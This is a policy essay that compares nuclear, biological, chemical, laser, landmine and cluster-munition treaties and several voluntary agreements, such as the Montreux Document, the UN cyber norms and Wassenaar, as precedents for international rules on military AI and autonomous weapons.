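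Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check whether such a state has diverted uranium or plutonium to a bomb. But Article VI, which commits the parties to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, sets no deadline, and inspectors cannot measure good faith. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, Israel and Pakistan also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

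The treaty has still done much of what its drafters wanted. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. This is partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies, but inspections also made secret programmes riskier.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years and make decisions by consensus. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document, the third failure in a row, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear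 sites that were under international safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", never put the text forward for adoption.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that a single regional issue deadlocked the conference, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such issues. That change alone would probably not prevent deadlock. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section of the text, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing splits over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's original bargain. States remain bound by the treaty even when a review conference fails.

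For developing states, the NPT is the main precedent for exchanging restraint for technology. It also gives supporters of rules on military AI some hope. In 2019, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas compared nuclear weapons with military AI and argued that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control.

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails mainly because a targeting program doesn't need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Its owner can also copy it in seconds. A cut-off date like the treaty's would not work either, because so many armed forces already have some military AI. If developing states do seek a similar exchange, they would be wise to ask for promises as specific as the ones they make, with dates and sums of money, which the treaty's Article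 VI lacks.

### What inspections added

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The main possessors joined, and the treaty promised cooperation in peaceful biology to states without such weapons.

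The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. The parties later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. Drug companies also feared exposure of their secrets.

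The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, and it lists chemicals that need particular attention. States declare their stocks and relevant factories to a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors. Almost every state has joined, including Russia and the United States, which had the largest declared stocks. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that the parties had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

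Inspections did not prevent all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later found that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Unlike in the Soviet case, an international body collected the evidence and identified Syrian forces as responsible. Members can also vote when they fail to reach consensus, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

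The inspection system needed companies' help because many chemicals used in weapons also have civilian uses. One ingredient of mustard gas, for instance, is used in ballpoint ink. In September 1989, Australia invited governments and chemical manufacturers to a conference in Canberra, which more than 60 countries attended. The manufacturers wanted to protect their reputation, since Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with supplies from Western companies. Their representatives condemned the weapons and offered to help governments conclude a treaty.

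The practical work that accompanied this statement was probably more important. Companies let governments rehearse inspections at working plants and helped design rules that let a factory protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. American manufacturers later lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly for commercial reasons, since it restricts trade in some chemicals with states that stay out.

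States without chemical weapons received promises of help if they suffered a chemical attack and of freer trade in chemicals for peaceful use. Some developing states have complained ever since that Western suppliers kept their own export controls anyway. They now make the same complaint about AI.

The purpose test is probably the most useful part of both conventions for military AI. Many governments want rules that apply to how AI is used instead of to the technology itself, and these treaties show how to write them. This supports Human Rights Watch's argument for borrowing parts of older law. Canberra is also a precedent for involving AI companies early. However, the chemical industry later accepted compulsory inspections, whereas UNIDIR's framework for AI companies is voluntary.

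Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in 2022 that AI is hard to control because it is widely available, has many civilian uses and is still developing. A nerve-agent plant needs unusual equipment and leaves chemical traces, but software need not leave anything for an inspector to sample. In this respect the biological convention may be a closer precedent than the chemical one, because a germ culture, like a program, is small and easy to copy. A major power violated the biological convention for nearly two decades before admitting it.

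### Why states gave up blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding lasers by consensus. These are the only weapons they have banned before armies used them widely, which makes the protocol the favourite precedent of those who want the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons.

When states were negotiating the protocol on blinding lasers, the United States had several laser programmes and a Chinese company was showing a portable model at arms fairs. The ICRC had brought together doctors, lawyers and military specialists to study what such lasers would do to soldiers, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. The United States opposed a ban until the Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995, weeks before states were due to decide on the protocol.

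The narrow definition made the change easier. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. An army may still use a laser to measure distance, guide a bomb or disable a camera, even if the beam might accidentally blind someone. Military planners gave up very little, and they protected their own soldiers from permanent blindness. All five permanent members of the Security Council eventually joined. States without the weapon received the same protection, along with a ban on transfers, but no aid or technology. The protocol has no inspectors, but inspections seem to have been hardly necessary because few armies wanted the weapon.

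Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser ban to CCW delegates in 2015 as a model for autonomous weapons. The comparison has strengths, because the forum is the same and the main military powers accepted the laser ban. The laser case also shows that a government can quickly drop its opposition to a ban once it decides a weapon is not worth the stigma.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the Human Rights Watch memorandum failed to address crucial distinctions between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, though she agreed that new regulation was necessary. Those differences have since grown. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but warships already had guns that could fire without an operator's approval, and armed forces now use AI in several wars. A ban on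 all autonomous weapons would therefore remove weapons that militaries value.

The laser protocol defines the weapons it bans by what their designers intended, so it doesn't restrict other lasers, while the definition of autonomous weapons that CCW parties accepted in September 2026 is based on what a system can do and covers far more equipment. A protocol closer to the laser precedent would prohibit a small group of weapons by purpose, such as those designed to target people, as the ICRC proposes. Armies would find even this harder to accept than the laser ban, because they expect to fight people and had no comparable need to blind them.

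### How middle powers left the CCW

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, where 50 states endorsed the aim. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with a request to return within 14 months to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the first drafts. States met in Brussels and then in Oslo, where the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

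Developing states, many of which had landmines on their own territory, helped lead the process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty. South Africa held a conference for African governments and then chaired the negotiations in Oslo. Campaigners attended the negotiations, commented on drafts and brought survivors to meet delegates. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, but the other governments refused to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to Delval and Rogers (2026). China, Russia and the United States did not join.

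The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. When the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, forty-six of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Laos and Lebanon had direct experience of the harm unexploded submunitions cause, and Zambia organised African support for a strict text. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

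The major powers then tried to use the consensus forum against the new treaty. In April 2009 China, Russia, the United States and others met in Geneva to seek what Human Rights Watch (2009) called a "far weaker treaty". The effort failed in 2011, when about 50 states rejected a text that would have let armies keep many of these weapons. The consensus rule that had prevented a ban in 2006 now allowed the convention's supporters to protect it.

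Both treaties define the weapon in physical terms. An anti-personnel mine is one that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. The ban does not cover mines that a soldier fires by remote control or anti-vehicle mines. The cluster convention exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions only if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has two electronic safeguards against becoming a dud. Both treaties provide for helping affected states with clearance and the care of victims.

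Neither treaty has an inspectorate. States report on their own conduct, and campaigners check those reports against evidence from the field. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* calls this work "civil society-based verification" and the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have copied this approach. Steve Goose, of Human Rights Watch, wrote that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was modelled on the landmine, cluster-munition and laser campaigns. A lack of supporting states is unlikely to be the obstacle. Campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026, about twice as many as began either the landmine or the cluster-munition process. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which helped to lead the work on cluster munitions, were among the seven states that proposed negotiations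 on autonomous weapons that month.

The mine and cluster munition treaties also deal with subject matter similar to military AI. The mine treaty allows an explosive that a person fires and bans one that its victim sets off, so it already makes human control the test of a lawful weapon. The cluster convention is a more awkward precedent because it treats a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard that makes harm over a wide area less likely. Negotiators could borrow the convention's method of setting several conditions at once, but they would have to explain why they now regard the same ability as a danger.

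One argument against comparing autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines is that their military value differs. Scharre and Lamberth hold that states give up a weapon more readily when they consider it horrible and not very useful. By the 1990s many officers thought they could manage without mines, whereas armed forces expect autonomous weapons to become more important. Mines also produced visible victims long after the fighting ended, and Landmine Monitor (2025) notes that clearing mined land can take decades. A drone that returns to base leaves nothing in the field, and a survivor may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

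Compliance is also easier to verify for cluster munitions than for autonomous weapons. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but campaigners who documented a drone strike would have trouble proving a breach without the drone owner's records.

### What changed outside the treaties

Supporters of humanitarian treaties argue that a ban can influence even governments that reject it, and American conduct on landmines is good evidence for this. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but mostly followed its terms for decades. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, records that it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used such mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for humanitarian mine clearance than any other country. It also refrained from transferring mines until 2024.

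That restraint depended on policy, which later changed. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines and left many decisions to commanders. Under a treaty, the United States could still have made such a change, but it would first have had to give notice and explain its reasons to the other parties.

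The Convention on Cluster Munitions has had mixed results. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of the weapons by any party since it joined. Parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, containing 179 million submunitions. These are large changes in conduct, but states that depended on the weapon were less likely to join.

Among states that have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, voting for it at the UN General Assembly is a poor guide to behaviour. The convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 20 such states that regularly vote for the Assembly's resolution supporting it. They include China, where campaigners found evidence of new production, and Thailand, which used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025. Large majorities for resolutions on military AI may be an equally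 poor guide to how states will act.

Votes for the cluster-munition resolution also fell, from between 144 and 148 a year in 2021 to 2023 to 121 in 2024, then rose to 138 in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that annual casualties had dropped substantially since 2008. But a year later, Mines Action Canada reported at least 1,063 casualties for 2025, one of the highest totals on record. Ukraine accounted for 927 of them. Both armies in the war there use cluster munitions, and neither government has joined the ban.

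### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to withdraw from a multilateral humanitarian treaty that bans an entire class of weapons. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025. MAG, a demining charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five governments cited the threat from Russia.

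A party can leave the treaty six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Delval and Rogers conclude that the five states left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow, and the other parties rejected the move at their meeting that December. They called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty, but could do little more. The *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

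Analysts disagree about whether the five states needed mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the withdrawals were meant more to show resolve than to add a defence option, and that mines might harm a country's own citizens more than its enemies. Delval and Rogers agree that the announcements were partly a signal, but they consider it a useful one and add that dense Russian minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. Both accounts may be right, since a signal deters only if the enemy expects the weapon to work. Plans by Finland, Lithuania and Poland to produce new mines suggest that the withdrawals were not purely symbolic.

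The withdrawals damaged the mine treaty more than the drop in membership shows. The treaty had 166 parties before them and has 162 now, including Lebanon, which has since joined. No party far from Russia has left, but a promise to give up a weapon is easy to keep until a state thinks it may need one. Six parties that expected a war with Russia, or were already fighting one, either left or tried to suspend their obligations. At the December 2025 meeting, the remaining parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this wording did not reflect how serious the consequences were.

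The withdrawals also show that the treaty had some force. Five governments went through their parliaments or cabinets, gave notice and published reasons rather than quietly ignoring the ban. A state that has only endorsed a political declaration can abandon it without doing any of this.

This is worrying for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Four of the five states, all but Finland, also declined to endorse REAIM's A Coruña text, and Russia's neighbours have watched drones shape the war in Ukraine. Drafters would have to decide whether states at war could leave the treaty. Barring them from leaving, as the mine treaty does, might lead nervous governments to stay out or leave early, but letting them leave might remove the treaty's protection just when civilians needed it. Software makes the problem worse because an army could switch a drone to autonomous attack on the day its notice expired,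 whereas a state that leaves the mine treaty must still buy or make mines.

### The six treaties compared

The main possessors joined only three of the five treaties that ban a weapon outright. The Soviet Union cheated on one of these three, and possessors saw limited use for the weapons banned by the other two. The five recognised possessors stayed in the NPT because it let them keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. In none of these six treaties did major powers give up a weapon they expected to become more important and submit to effective inspection.

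| Treaty | Did the main possessors join? | Was the weapon clearly defined? | Could anyone check compliance? | What did states without it receive? | What did non-state participants do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five did, though China and France only in 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan never did | A test date settles which states may have the weapon; the text does not define it | Yes for states without the weapon; no for disarmament | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Little in the drafting, which governments controlled |
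| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated | By purpose | No inspectors | Cooperation in peaceful biology | Drug companies later resisted intrusive inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, with a few holdouts | By purpose, with lists of chemicals | Yes, through declarations and inspections | Help if attacked and a promise of freer trade | Manufacturers helped to design and test inspections |
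| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Yes | Yes, very narrowly | No inspectors, and little need for them | Protection for their soldiers | The ICRC gathered evidence; campaigners publicised programmes |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | No: China, Russia and the United States stayed out | Yes, by what sets off the mine | States' reports and campaigners' monitoring | Help with clearance and victims | Campaigners joined the talks and now monitor compliance |
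| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | No: China, Russia and the United States stayed out | Yes, partly by number and weight | States' reports and campaigners' monitoring | Help with clearance and victims | Campaigners joined the talks and now monitor compliance |

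## What do earlier voluntary agreements show?

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty often settle for a voluntary text, as they have at the REAIM summits. Four earlier agreements of this kind cover private military companies, cyber operations, the bombing of towns and exports of sensitive goods. None has led to a treaty. Governments have written parts of two of them into national law, and those two have had the most visible effects.

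### Private military companies

After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States and its allies hired thousands of armed guards from private companies, and many people believed that no law clearly applied to them. Switzerland and the ICRC started talks about this in early 2006. After four intergovernmental meetings, the participants adopted the Montreux Document by consensus in September 2008, according to *The Montreux Document*, from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The 17 states named in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* include the United Kingdom and the United States, which hired the companies; Afghanistan, Iraq and Sierra Leone, where companies had worked; and China.

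The first part of the Montreux Document sets out what existing law requires of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. A government that hires guards, for example, keeps its own duties under humanitarian law. The second part recommends good practices, such as licensing and supervision. *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*, also from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counts 27 obligations and 73 good practices. Because the text created no new obligations, states could join easily, and 61 now support it. But growth has slowed. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Participating States of the Montreux Document* shows only nine new states between April 2015 and June 2025, seven of them European. Russia, whose Wagner Group fought in Ukraine and several African countries, never joined.

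The document is addressed mainly to states, so companies signed a separate code of conduct in 2010. Three years later, governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association, ICoCA, to oversee the code, and each of the three holds a third of the board seats. ICoCA certifies and monitors companies and handles complaints. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports 177 companies, 85 of them certified, along with 60 civil society groups and eight governments. More of the companies operate in Iraq than in any other country, but neither Iraq nor any other low- or middle-income state is among the eight governments.

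For some security firms, signing the voluntary code has become a condition of doing business. The certificate is valuable because clients require it, and ICoCA reports that more of them now do. Since 2015, Swiss law has also required companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to sign the code.

The complaints procedure has a weaker record. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* lists 48 complaints from 2015 to 2024, which led to ten findings that a member had violated the code. In 2025 ICoCA received nine more complaints and expelled no members. These are very few complaints for companies working in 106 countries and territories. Good conduct may partly explain the low number, but so may fear or ignorance of the procedure. Iraq is ICoCA's largest market, yet staff take complaints in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and may ask a member organisation for help with other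 languages, including Arabic.

In December 2024, eleven years after its founding, ICoCA carried out its first field-based review, at the North Mara mine in Tanzania, where UN human rights experts had alleged abuses. The reviewers found no credible evidence against the certified company, but their remit did not cover the police. Funding also constrains ICoCA. Companies' fees provided 39 per cent of its income in 2024, which gives it a reason to keep members, and its reserves fell by more than half that year.

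### How the UN cyber talks opened up

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for what states do in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should respond to other states' requests for help, for example, and should not intentionally damage power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that year. After a later expert group failed to agree in 2017, the Assembly set up a new expert group and an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. All members endorsed the norms again through the working group's 2021 report.

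A second working group met for eleven sessions between 2021 and 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, analysed 3,210 statements from it. They found that the number of African states speaking doubled at some later sessions. Overall participation grew less, and between 71 and 92 states spoke at each session, fewer than half of the UN's members. Some of the others relied on a regional group to speak for them. More states spoke in the general sessions than in those where delegates negotiated the text, so many of the newcomers were absent from the debate over wording.

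Fellowships helped more women speak in the UN cyber talks. One programme paid for 30 to 35 women diplomats to attend a session in February 2020, which led to the first gender parity in any First Committee process, according to a document in UNIDIR's database of cyber policies, the Cyber Policy Portal. In the second working group, women made 37 per cent of interventions at the first session and 55 per cent at the sixth. Dominioni and Persi Paoli directly credit the fellowship. By 2025 it offered training as well as travel, and UNIDIR taught 40 fellows from 34 states for four days before the last session (UNIDIR 2025). The ONE Conference's *Cyber Diplomacy Through the WiC Fellowship* counts more than 110 women fellows in total, from 55 small, developing or underrepresented states. These figures are good evidence about attendance and speaking, but not about influence on the text. The programme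 depends on seven donor governments, and states have agreed only to keep discussing a UN fund for training.

The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, sent delegations questions before each session and left the hardest issues until late, including what should follow the working group. Western governments favoured a "programme of action" centred on carrying out existing norms, while Russia wanted another working group that could develop new ones. Gafoor combined features of both under the neutral name "permanent mechanism". States agreed to it in July 2025, partly because many delegations feared having to staff two rival processes.

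The compromise did not settle the dispute. When the new body, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in July 2026, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. The body decides by consensus and has no end date. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that the working group's deadline forced states to agree on texts, and that a permanent body will need another source of urgency. Diplomats designing the structured dialogue on military AI could avoid this problem by giving it a final date.

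More governments took part than before, but access became harder for outsiders as the process became permanent. Under the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), organisations that already have consultative status at the UN only need to register their interest, but a single government can block any other applicant without giving a reason. Before the July session, governments blocked 50 of 92 applicants, many of them network operators and researchers who had contributed for years. Two smaller thematic groups, due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, may still hear from outside experts, though states disagree about how freely.

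### Who follows the cyber norms?

Few governments have explained how they apply the norms. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that have published national papers. Pawlak also identifies 55 EU measures that fit the norms, from infrastructure rules to cybersecurity agencies. Most do not mention the norms, so the EU might well have adopted those measures anyway. The EU has found it easier to implement duties to act than duties to refrain, which leave little for a government to report.

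The norms have been least effective at restraining states. Chatham House (2026) recounts that Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, for an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest telecom operator. If the accusation is right, Russia acted against the norms after endorsing them and publishing a paper on how it applies them.

No UN body decides who carried out an attack. Governments accuse one another publicly but often cannot release their evidence without exposing intelligence sources. *After the Checklist* (Priyandita, 2026) describes the same weakness in Southeast Asia, where states have a checklist for applying the norms but no shared way to establish who broke them.

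### Explosive weapons in towns

Ireland led the negotiations on a political declaration about the use of explosive weapons, such as artillery shells and large bombs, in populated areas. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *EWIPA Dublin Conference 2022* reports that 83 countries adopted it on 18 November 2022. They promised that their armed forces would adopt policies to avoid civilian harm, including by restricting or refraining from the use of these weapons "as appropriate". Simon Coveney, then Ireland's foreign minister, predicted that the declaration would "change how militaries operate in populated areas", as quoted in *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons* by INEW, a campaign network.

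Endorsers met in Oslo in April 2024 and in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2025. The second meeting drew defence officials and members of armed forces as well as diplomats, according to UNIDIR (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Statements of the Second International Conference of the EWIPA Declaration* (2025) lists the Central African Republic, Lesotho, Sierra Leone and Sudan among the speakers.

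Support has grown slowly. MAG reported after the San José meeting that Honduras and Thailand had brought the number of endorsing states to 90. Mozambique, which had hosted a regional conference on the subject in 2017, announced at the meeting that it intended to endorse the text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed it, but China, India, Israel and Russia have not.

The declaration has no inspectors and no compulsory reports, so campaigners do most of the monitoring. Three years after Dublin, PAX was still calling on governments to turn their commitments into concrete measures in *States must step up action against bombing and shelling* (2025). A change in conduct would be hard to detect anyway, because armies rarely disclose the strikes they decided against. Of the four precedents, this declaration is the closest in form to the REAIM texts and has the least evidence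 of results so far.

### The suppliers' club

The Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated exports of arms and sensitive technology since 1996. It succeeded a Cold War committee through which Western governments had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Members must make or export such goods. India became the 42nd member in 2017. Argentina, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye also belong, but China and most developing states do not.

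Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government still decides for itself which sales to allow, and tells the others about certain sales it has refused. The arrangement is not legally binding, but the European Union and the United States copy the lists into their export laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence can face prosecution. Israel and Singapore, which are not members, base their own lists on Wassenaar's.

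In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools used to break into computers to its export control list. Security researchers protested that the wording would also stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders, and members narrowed it in 2017. A rule on military AI could cause similar problems if it went straight into customs law without software developers checking the draft.

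Consensus has also become an obstacle, because Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists. In 2024 the United States and several partners went outside the arrangement to introduce matching controls on items such as quantum computers.

A small group with similar interests could agree on detailed rules and apply them quickly. The burden fell on buyers, who had no say in the lists and cannot appeal to the arrangement if they are refused. Developing states that now complain about AI exports are partly objecting to this way of making rules.

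### Do voluntary rules lead to law or replace it?

The four cases give little support, at the international level, to the idea that voluntary principles lead to a treaty. Supporters often present such principles as a first step towards one, and UNIDIR's researchers have proposed that sequence for military AI. Eighteen years after Montreux, a working group under the UN Human Rights Council has a draft convention on private military companies that would extend to services in cyberspace and outer space, but Chatham House considers a binding instrument "still some way off". The cyber norms are eleven years old and Wassenaar is thirty, and neither has produced a treaty. The explosive-weapons declaration is too recent to be strong evidence either way.

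These four agreements are a biased sample, because a list of voluntary agreements leaves out any that became treaties. One voluntary procedure that did become binding covered trade in dangerous chemicals. Two UN bodies introduced it in 1989, and it called for exporters to seek an importing country's consent before shipping certain pesticides. States made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. Importers in poorer countries needed information that sellers had, much as buyers of military AI do now.

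The best evidence for the opposite claim, that voluntary rules displace law, is a British statement in the Cyber Policy Portal. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. One of the eleven cyber norms applies much the same rule to cyber operations, but uses the word "should". The United Kingdom argues that because states have called this a non-binding norm, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific legal duty in cyberspace. Another government says in the same portal that the norms do not replace or alter binding obligations.

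EU Cyber Direct's *Conceptual ambiguity of international norms on state behaviour in cyberspace* points out that a victim's options depend heavily on whether an attack broke the law or only a norm. If it broke the law, the victim may be able to respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. If it broke only a norm, the victim is limited to lawful but unfriendly steps, such as expelling diplomats.

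Voluntary norms can also become an argument against a treaty. Pawlak recommends that governments document how they apply the cyber norms, partly to counter Russia, Cuba, Iran and others who say that the world needs binding rules. States already disagreed about this before the norms were agreed in 2015. Their positions also depend on the subject. Russia wants binding law on cyber operations but resists it on autonomous weapons, while several EU members take the reverse position. On this evidence, voluntary rules seldom stop a treaty that states want, but they help governments that already oppose one to argue against it.

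Drafters can reduce the risk that states treat legal duties as optional. The Montreux Document keeps legal obligations and good practices in separate parts, which makes it harder to mistake a duty for a suggestion. The REAIM text from A Coruña is less clear because it invites states to conduct legal reviews of military AI, even though Article 36 already obliges many of them to review new weapons. A government that wanted to avoid a review might cite the invitation as a sign that the duty was optional.

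### The follow-up that made a difference

| Agreement | Who takes part | Follow-up | Most visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document and industry code | 61 states; 177 companies under the code | Forum for states; certification, monitoring and complaints for companies | Clients and Swiss law require companies to accept the code |
| UN cyber norms | All UN members | Permanent UN body; directory of contacts | Wider participation in the talks; little sign of restraint |
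| Explosive-weapons declaration | 90 states | Conferences; campaigners' monitoring | No clear change in conduct yet |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 supplier states | Control lists; notices of refused sales | Export licensing under national law |

All four agreements have regular meetings, so meetings do not explain the difference. Wassenaar and the industry code also let people outside the foreign ministry impose penalties through routine decisions. Under Wassenaar, a licensing officer can refuse an export, and under the industry code, a client can reject a guard company that has no certificate. Neither has to wait for governments to agree that a violation has occurred.

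Of the other two, the UN's cyber directory comes closest to this. It lists officials whom a government can call during an incident, and states practised using it in March 2025. Such a call could prevent a misunderstanding, but the directory does not penalise anyone who ignores the norms. The A Coruña text encourages contact directories for military AI, which could follow the same design.

The certificate is the more useful model for developing states because it does not require the agreement of the United States or Russia, and the buyer enforces it through a contract. One small defence ministry has little leverage over a large supplier, but if several demanded the same test records, the supplier would have a commercial reason to produce them.

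## Do agreed principles change what armed forces do?

Several armed forces have written rules that resemble the agreed principles, though some rules are older than the principles. There is much less evidence that the principles change how those forces fight. The table separates four kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can prove.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
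| Endorsement | A government accepts the wording in public | Whether anyone in its armed forces has acted on it |
| National policy | Named officials have a duty to apply the principle | Whether units carry out the policy |
| Procurement and testing | A purchase or a delivery depended on the principle | Whether soldiers use the system as the testers did |
| Conduct in war | Practice held up, or failed, under pressure | Usually the reason, because the records are secret |

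A government may order its forces to keep humans responsible and buy well-tested software, but employ too few people to check the results.

It is unclear how many endorsing states have even published a policy. After the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR credited the regional consultations with giving the international debate "regional and national relevance", but it did not say how many states had published one.

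### Human responsibility in national rules

Human responsibility for the use of force is the easiest principle to trace because it recurs in many texts. In 2019 the parties to the CCW agreed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", as Bruun and colleagues record. The REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 contain similar commitments. The idea appears in the American, British and NATO rules as follows.

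| Rule | Date | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | November 2012, revised January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | October 2021, revised July 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI | November 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |

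The British and NATO wording comes from a comparison by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The American wording comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive.

The Pentagon issued its directive more than a year before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, and NATO adopted its principles before the first REAIM summit. American and allied diplomats may well have brought existing national wording to the talks, rather than the national rules resulting from international agreement. The British publication came two months after the Seoul summit, which the United Kingdom had co-hosted, but it built on a policy that the defence ministry had published in 2022.

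All three rules also depend on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the American directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. An officer with 20 minutes to check a target and one with 20 seconds could both meet that standard. Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 revision had replaced "shall" with "will". A Pentagon official told the group that the change only followed the department's style guide.

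The directive has another gap, which affects Maven. Officials usually apply its definition of an autonomous weapon with a drone or missile in mind. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The paper favors faster US adoption of autonomy, so support for closing this gap is not limited to people who want to slow the technology down.

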